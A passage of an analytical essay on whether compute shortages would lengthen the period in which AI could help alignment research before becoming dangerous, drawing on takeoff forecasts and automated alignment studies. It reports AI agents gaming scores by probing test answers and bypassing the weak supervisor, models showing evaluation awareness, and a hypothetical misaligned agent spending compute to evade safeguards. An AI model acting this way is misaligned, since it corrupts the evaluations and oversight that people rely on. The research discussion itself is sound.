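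The example so far leaves out diminishing returns, treating late discoveries as no harder than early ones. Suppose instead that the returns to software research (r) are 2, that software used to improve tenfold a year, and that better software doesn't increase the supply of useful experiments. The three-year gap is then a thousandfold improvement. With all compute fixed, making that improvement would take 16 months at ρ = −0.2, nearly 5 years at ρ = −0.4 and 13 years at ρ = −1.

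The last two figures exceed 36 months because the old pace relied on compute growth, which has now stopped. Automation still helps, since a fixed number of human researchers with the same chips would need about 27 years. But companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for that long. If all compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, the windows shrink to the lengths in the table. These lengths are almost the same if software used to improve only threefold a year and r is 1, except that the window at ρ = 0 is 2.5 months.

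A longer gap, such as ten years, lengthens every window in proportion in the simple example. With diminishing returns and growing compute, it also makes the speed ceiling much more important. At ρ = −0.4, unlimited labor multiplies research effort by at most 5.7. If compute and staff both grew 3.3-fold a year, human researchers alone would reach that level of effort 17 months later, so automation can bring the end of the window forward by at most 17 months. The limit is 7 months at ρ = −1 and 35 months at ρ = −0.2.

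Those limits take up much or all of a three-year gap but only a small part of a ten-year one. On the same assumptions, a ten-year gap would take about 9 years to cross at ρ = −1, 8 years at ρ = −0.4, 7 years at ρ = −0.2, and 3 months at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. The case for a window of years is therefore strongest if AI has to improve a lot between becoming useful and becoming dangerous.

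The shortest windows in the table are probably too short. Since a training run can take three months or more, a company couldn't train even one new model from scratch in a one-month window. Ord argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when companies could no longer shorten the feedback loop from one generation of AI to the next. This limit applies whatever the elasticity is. Companies could partly avoid it by improving models they have already trained, or by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs.

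### Forethought's forecast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, forecasts progress after AI has fully automated AI research. They simulate only software progress, with all compute held fixed. In the simulation, as in Forethought's survey, automation multiplies cognitive labor by 900. They find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

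These are years of total progress, and they assume that software previously supplied half of it. Fitting three years into one therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. If dangerous AI were three years of total progress beyond full automation, the forecast would imply about a 60% chance that it arrived within a year and about a 40% chance within four months. This is an inference, since the forecast covers the speed of progress, not alignment. The alignment window would probably be longer, because AI can help alignment researchers before it can do their whole job.

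Experiment compute affects the forecast in two places, one of which is the initial speed-up in software progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this speed-up is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. They drew on surveys, thought experiments and a Cobb-Douglas calculation that gave 15, then chose lower numbers to be conservative. With a compute share of one-half and 900 times as much labor, the CES formula gives a speed-up of 2 at ρ = −1, 8 at about ρ = −0.25 and 30 at ρ = 0. Their range therefore allows for a severe shortage of experiments at the start, even though their simulation assumes an elasticity of 1.

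The other place is the returns to software research. Forethought measures them for cognitive labor alone, with compute fixed, so progress accelerates if they exceed 1. The estimate starts at 1.4, from data on computer vision, and Davidson and Houlden adjust it step by step:

- up to 2.8, because better training methods make AI more capable as well as cheaper
- up to 4, to include improvements made after initial training
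- down to 3, because experiment compute no longer grows
- down to 1.7, because researchers no longer get larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI automates research

The cut from 4 to 3 looks small because, if compute and the number of researchers used to grow equally fast, the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights requires halving the returns when compute stops growing. Halving them and then making the remaining adjustments gives about 0.8, so progress would slow after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and were not becoming more numerous. They also think experiments limit post-training less.

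A stronger bottleneck would greatly change the headline results. Six years of software progress in one year requires an average speed-up of 6, but at ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, the speed-up cannot exceed 5.7. The 60% would fall to zero unless compute grew or better software allowed more useful experiments. At ρ = −0.2, three years of progress in one would still be possible, but ten years in one would require an average speed-up of 20, which takes 100,000 times the original labor even if ideas don't get harder to find.

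Ho gives a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year, which shows how much the elasticity can matter. That gain equals about five years of total progress at the tenfold annual rate Forethought assumes, so Forethought's own probability for it should be between 20% and 60%.

Two other versions of the simulation give similar results. In one, companies use part of their software gains to shorten training runs as progress accelerates, and the chances barely change. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, probably because this version also assumes higher returns and more room for improvement.

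All the versions assume that software efficiency eventually reaches a limit, between a million and ten quadrillion times its level when AI first automates research. Davidson and Houlden say they are especially uncertain about this limit and "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, treats experiment compute differently in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one. The model treats coding labor and compute as slight complements, with a median ρ of about −0.155.

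In this model, a compute shortage limits the gains from faster coding, so once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less. Better research taste continues to help because it gets more out of each experiment, which has the same effect as adding compute. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if coding and compute are complements, provided that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

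With Eli Lifland's parameters, this happens in 38% of simulations. In the median case, taste alone is not enough, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. In some simulations the explosion stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company gets more compute.

The time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is a rough proxy for the alignment window. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this transition would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model's probabilities were 26% and 43%. He went higher partly because companies with vast amounts of AI labor could shift to research that needs less compute, which the model leaves out, and partly because he expected AI to speed up hardware research and production.

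As of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

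The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues interpret as showing that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speedup this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They therefore kept only the simulations that matched it, and in those the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-times speedup in May 2026.

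This filter probably removes many simulations in which compute is a tight constraint, because AI labor would rarely speed up progress so much in them. Removing them is reasonable if AI labor alone caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra experiment compute probably contributed. If AI accounts for 44% of a doubling, as he has calculated elsewhere, rather than METR's 80%, simulations should match an acceleration of about 1.4 times instead of 1.7. More of the simulations with a tight compute constraint would then pass the filter.

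However, the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher doesn't depend much on further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated recent progress in research taste in a straight line, which assumes that automation speeds up progress no further, and got July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. A bottleneck that prevented further acceleration would therefore leave the date in 2027. It could matter more afterward, when the model relies on superhuman researchers to improve AI quickly.

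Factors other than compute could also slow that later stage. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern AI research, and AI may need data from other fields to become superhuman in them. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes the AI Futures model so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a test result will prove valuable in real use. With the same assumed growth in compute, this change moves the predicted date for AI that outperforms top experts from mid-2027 to February 2029. An alignment window could therefore last longer than compute limits alone would suggest.

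A proposal to restrict compute deliberately gives a sense of what a much tighter limit would do. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies move chips from capabilities work to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a company without a cap devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities work, so the cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters.

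This cut applies to compute for training and for the AI systems that do the research, as well as for experiments. In the CES formula, cutting experiment compute and labor by the same proportion slows research by that proportion whatever the elasticity is, so the estimate doesn't help to determine ρ. It does show that even a drastic restriction may gain only about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

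Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, similarly argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. By that standard, the few months between the factory elasticity and Davidson's range in the worked example would not be enough, but they could still be valuable to someone who thinks alignment researchers are close to a solution.

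### The start of the window and the supply of chips

A compute shortage can delay the start of the window as well as its end. AI 2027's original timelines model counted only labor as an input to software progress. When the AI Futures Project added experiment compute in 2025, its median date for a superhuman coder moved about a year later. Other changes, such as accounting for ideas getting harder to find, added about four more years. A superhuman coder would be very useful to alignment researchers, so at least part of the year added by experiment compute would pass before AI could help them most.

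The elasticity should affect the start of the window less than the end, because labor is less plentiful at the start. Suppose the window opens once software has advanced as much as it would in a year at the old pace, and AI multiplies labor by only 10 until then. With equal weights and fixed compute, the window opens after 6.6 months at ρ = −1, 4.9 at −0.4, 4.3 at −0.2 and 3.8 at 0. The range is less than three months, compared with 17 months for the length of the window in the original example. In addition, AI already does some alignment work, so much of any slowdown from now on would fall within the window.

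Growth in the supply of chips can then relax the limit. In the example with diminishing returns, letting compute grow 3.3-fold a year shortens the window from nearly five years to 19 months at ρ = −0.4, and from 16 months to 10 at ρ = −0.2. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's 2025 model gives a lower probability of a very slow takeoff than its predecessor because it includes growth in compute, which makes a company's shortage of experiments temporary.

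This growth matters more the longer the window lasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In most of its simulations, research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035, even without the fully automated coding and superhuman research taste behind the AI Futures Project's fastest scenarios. The forecast shows how much a steady supply of chips could achieve over a decade, though its dates may be too late because it predates the acceleration at Anthropic.

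According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year, or 2.8-fold, regardless of how fast AI improves. ronbodkin considers this reasonable for about two years, unless the market crashes. Over a longer window, successful AI could attract more investment in chips and ease the compute constraint further, while a crash could tighten it.

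A delayed start could even make the window shorter. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, takeoff tends to be slower when automation arrives later, but Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then and the first methods to succeed would probably use it so inefficiently that AI could quickly improve on them.

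## Would a compute shortage slow alignment research too?

A longer alignment window helps only if alignment research advances during it. In a talk at Anthropic (*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*), Carlsmith distinguished whether AI can do alignment research safely from whether it can do enough of it. Nobody knows how much is enough, but we can estimate how much AI could do in the window.

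In the simplest example from the previous section, AI becomes dangerous after three years' worth of progress at the old pace, automation multiplies cognitive labor by 1,000, and experiment compute stays fixed. The table shows how much alignment research would get done in that time, measured by how long it would have taken before automation. It compares three possibilities:

- Alignment research also gets 1,000 times the labor, but compute makes up only 10% of its spending, compared with 50% for capabilities research.
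- Alignment research gets the same labor and needs as much compute as capabilities research.
- People set the pace of alignment research, so neither AI labor nor compute speeds it up.

| ρ | Length of the window | Needs little compute | Needs as much compute | People set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 18 months | 15 years | 3 years | 18 months |
| −0.4 | 7 months | 63 years | 3 years | 7 months |
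| −0.2 | 3.5 months | 78 years | 3 years | 3.5 months |
| 0 | 1 month | 48 years | 3 years | 1 month |

The figures for research that needs little compute are far too high to take literally, because the formula doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. But they show that alignment research could progress much faster than capabilities research at any of these elasticities. If both kinds of research need the same share of compute, a shortage slows them equally, and an 18-month window contains no more alignment research than a one-month window. The elasticity matters most if people set the pace of alignment research, since each extra month of the window is then an extra month of research. These results are inferences from the CES formula, which researchers have applied to AI progress in general but not to alignment.

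### Alignment research on small models

Much of today's alignment research needs little compute because it uses a short period of extra training to change the behavior of an existing model, often a small one. Labor is scarcer than compute for this work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have many more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them.

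Their study, which Anthropic published in April 2026, automated research on a version of the problem of supervising AI smarter than its supervisors. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. A stronger model then trains on those labels, some of which are wrong. The aim is a score of 1, which means the strong model does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means it does no better than the weak model.

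Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings in a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies worked for a combined 800 hours, and running them and training the models cost about $18,000 in total. The models in the experiments had only half a billion and four billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours.

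In August, a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered more kinds of misbehavior. It looked at ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. An automated check rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

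The best methods reduced all ten failures. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that they closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight alignment researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the humans could not. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods,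 not that they are better researchers.

The experiments used very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and training each for 30 minutes would take about 800 chip-hours, or about 1/3,500 of the time DeepSeek-V3's final training run took on similar chips. If an H200 rents for about $3 an hour, each 30-minute run costs $1.50, whereas the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. For work like this, even the 10% compute share in the table is probably too high.

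Once AI does the thinking, though, compute becomes a larger part of the cost. An agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, roughly as much as the chip it trained on. A company that wanted a thousand times as much of this research would therefore need many more chips, though still few compared with a frontier training run.

### Questions that need large models

Methods that need little compute are less useful if they work only on small models. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and found no significant improvement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, not 0.97. This was a single attempt, and the researchers suspect that a better way of drawing out the large model's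 judgments might have worked. They also warn that some ideas that failed on their small models, such as ones involving reinforcement learning, might succeed on larger ones, so agents that test only small models may discard them.

Some misbehavior, such as evaluation awareness, hardly exists in small models. A model with evaluation awareness recognizes that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which found internal signs of evaluation awareness in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model behaved somewhat worse. An alignment method that looks successful on a small model could therefore fail on a larger model that can tell when it is being tested.

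Lermen also cites a study of openly available models in which evaluation awareness rose predictably with model size. If that trend is reliable, researchers could measure evaluation awareness in several small models and extrapolate to larger ones, as they do with new algorithms. But they would have to know what to look for, and Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are new in the most capable models, or were too minor in earlier ones for anyone to build a test.

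If most of the important questions were like this, alignment research would need more compute as models grew. A participant in the discussion of *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* notes that Anthropic has justified building frontier models partly by the need to do safety research on them. The participant argues that if Anthropic is right, using AI for alignment research may not scale well, because the experiments will need more and more compute.

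However, an experiment on a frontier model can be much smaller than the near-frontier experiments discussed so far, because the model already exists. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Both figures cover only the ten failures in the study, so they don't show that the resulting model was almost as safe overall as the released one.

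Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a company might do after alignment training. That test would take a lot of compute, because researchers would have to run the additional training too, perhaps several times. Testing whether a method prevents a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for days is similarly slow. If each test took three days instead of 30 minutes, the 150 or so attempts for one failure would take 144 times as much chip time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment might therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

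Alignment research is likely to need a larger share of compute as the window goes on, because researchers will solve the problems they can study with little compute and move on to rarer and slower ones. The later part of the window could then resemble the table's middle column, even if the early part resembles the column for research that needs little compute.

### How companies divide scarce compute

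How much compute alignment research gets depends on what AI companies allocate to it as well as on what it needs, and little is public about those allocations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, but none measures the share of compute that goes to safety research. No company gets above a D+ in existential safety, the category that includes technical safety research and has the index's lowest grades. Inference Magazine's rough guess is that safety research and several other uses together get a tenth of a company's compute.

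Other measures are indirect. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measures safety's share of the research that companies publish, but its author doubts that this share reflects their real priorities well. Companies also have reasons to publish safety research while keeping capabilities research secret.

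If alignment research gets only a small share of a company's compute, the company could increase that share a lot without slowing capabilities research much. Suppose 1% of the compute goes to alignment experiments and 10% to capabilities experiments. Moving one percentage point from capabilities to alignment would double the compute for alignment and cut the compute for capabilities by a tenth. If labor is so abundant that compute is the only limit on both kinds of research, alignment research would go twice as fast and capabilities research 10% slower, which would also slightly increase the time available for AI-assisted alignment.

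But a shortage makes a company less willing to give up chips, because compute matters more once labor is plentiful. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase in labor almost doubles the percentage by which losing a chip slows capabilities research. The pressure to take chips from alignment would be strongest during the window, and a company that gave in would waste much of the extra time the shortage had provided.

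AI agents may eventually make these decisions themselves. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned agent with authority over research could approve safety experiments that waste resources, or spend compute on learning to get around the company's safeguards. People still set the main research directions and make the most important decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating these too.

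### Research that waits for people

Some researchers think neither intelligence nor compute will limit alignment research. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues against what it calls the "big" version of the plan to automate alignment. That version holds that AI capability is the main limit on alignment research, so the research will speed up as the risks grow. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months. The table's column for research that needs little compute shows an extreme version of this, with decades of work done in a few months.

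The paper argues that the main obstacles are structural, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. More capable AI would not remove these obstacles by itself. For instance, a company would still need people with the authority to delay a release and a process for deciding when the evidence is good enough. If this is right, a critical period of 6–12 months would be too short for most of the work.

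It would also change which delays are useful. A compute shortage that only postpones the alignment window gives people more time to prepare, though it doesn't give AI more time to help. Institutions can develop before the window opens as well as during it, so on this view a late start would be nearly as valuable as a long window, provided companies use the extra time to build those institutions.

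Human judgment is another possible limit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The paper warns that where human judgment of a fuzzy task is systematically wrong, even AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous model is safe.

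One such task is deciding what a test result implies about how a model will behave in the real world. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

Another difficulty is combining many results. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is safe, but each had a 50% chance of missing a problem. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they would all miss the problem if it is wrong. Then the chance is about 10%, and running more experiments that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it, however much labor or compute a company has. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these hidden connections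 between results than human research, because the AI researchers are copies of one model or share training data.

They also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training AI on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that no human would. In one of their examples, an agent names the file for a secret test "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

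In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct their errors in time, because a company could release a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake. A longer window would help even if research went no faster, since researchers would have more time to find errors while AI was still too weak to cause a catastrophe. This is an inference, as Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss compute shortages.

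People would also have far too much to read. Lermen calculates that 10,000 AI researchers could produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time human readers could read about 100 million words. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic already flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and that people review about 50 of them.

### Will the same limits slow capabilities research?

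Waiting for people slows capabilities research as well. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. If that were true of whole projects, making the AI infinitely fast would make them only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waits would make them five times as fast. Waiting slows real projects less than this, because one person can run several sessions at once and attend to one while the others wait.

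In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that difficulties in evaluating research can also slow the automation of capabilities research, and that companies have commercial reasons to solve them. But he adds that mistakes in other fields may matter less than in alignment, and that science in general may be automated too late in an intelligence explosion to help with alignment.

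Capabilities researchers also need less human judgment, because they can usually measure whether a model got better at something. Bowkis and colleagues make this point, as does Lermen, who concludes that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies into handing the remaining human steps to AI. A benchmark can replace much of the human review in capabilities research, but a company that removes the reviewers from alignment research to save time may also remove its main way of noticing that something is wrong.

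### How much alignment research can be scored?

However, the Anthropic studies show that AI can make rapid progress on alignment problems where results are scored. *Takes on automating alignment* argues that researchers could create scored tasks for problems in many areas of alignment, including monitoring AI and controlling it if it is misaligned. It also suggests that people probably underestimate how much automated research can achieve, because the ability is so new.

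People may already matter less on such problems than they did a few months ago. In the April study, the nine agents did much better when the researchers gave each a different starting direction, even a vague one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that setting directions was the only meaningful role a human had played in the work (Clark 2026, *Import AI 454*). In the August study, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The kind of guidance differed between the two studies, though, and in both, people chose the problem and the scoring method.

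Choosing the score is difficult because the agents exploit its flaws. In the April study, some agents worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others skipped the weak teacher by running the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. The August study was better protected, and its monitors caught cheating in only 2.4% of the attempts, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

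Even a score achieved without cheating may measure the wrong thing. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish released models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An agent that optimized for those tests could make a model look safer without making it safer.

Solving scored problems could still help with research that is hard to score. Anthropic chose its April problem partly because a good general way to learn from a weak supervisor could be used to train AI for research that people find hard to judge. Carlsmith also thinks the hard-to-judge part of alignment research may be limited. In a reply to a reader of his essay, he compares much of the field to biology, physics and computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results. He is more worried about the rest, which resembles philosophy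 or predicting the future.

The size of that remainder determines how useful a compute shortage is. Suppose AI does part of alignment research instantly, while people do the rest at the old pace. The next table shows how large AI's part must be for alignment research to speed up as much as capabilities research does in the worked example.

| ρ | Speed-up of capabilities research | Share of alignment research that AI must take over |
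| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 | 50% |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 79% |
| −0.2 | 10 | 90% |
| 0 | 32 | 97% |

At ρ = −0.4, people could still do a fifth of the work without alignment research falling behind, but at ρ = 0 they could do only about 3%. AI would have to do less of the work if it also made the people faster, and more if checking its results gave them extra work. Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. If people had to design and check the evaluations, and this was a tenth of the work, alignment research could speed up at most tenfold, however many agents and chips a company had.
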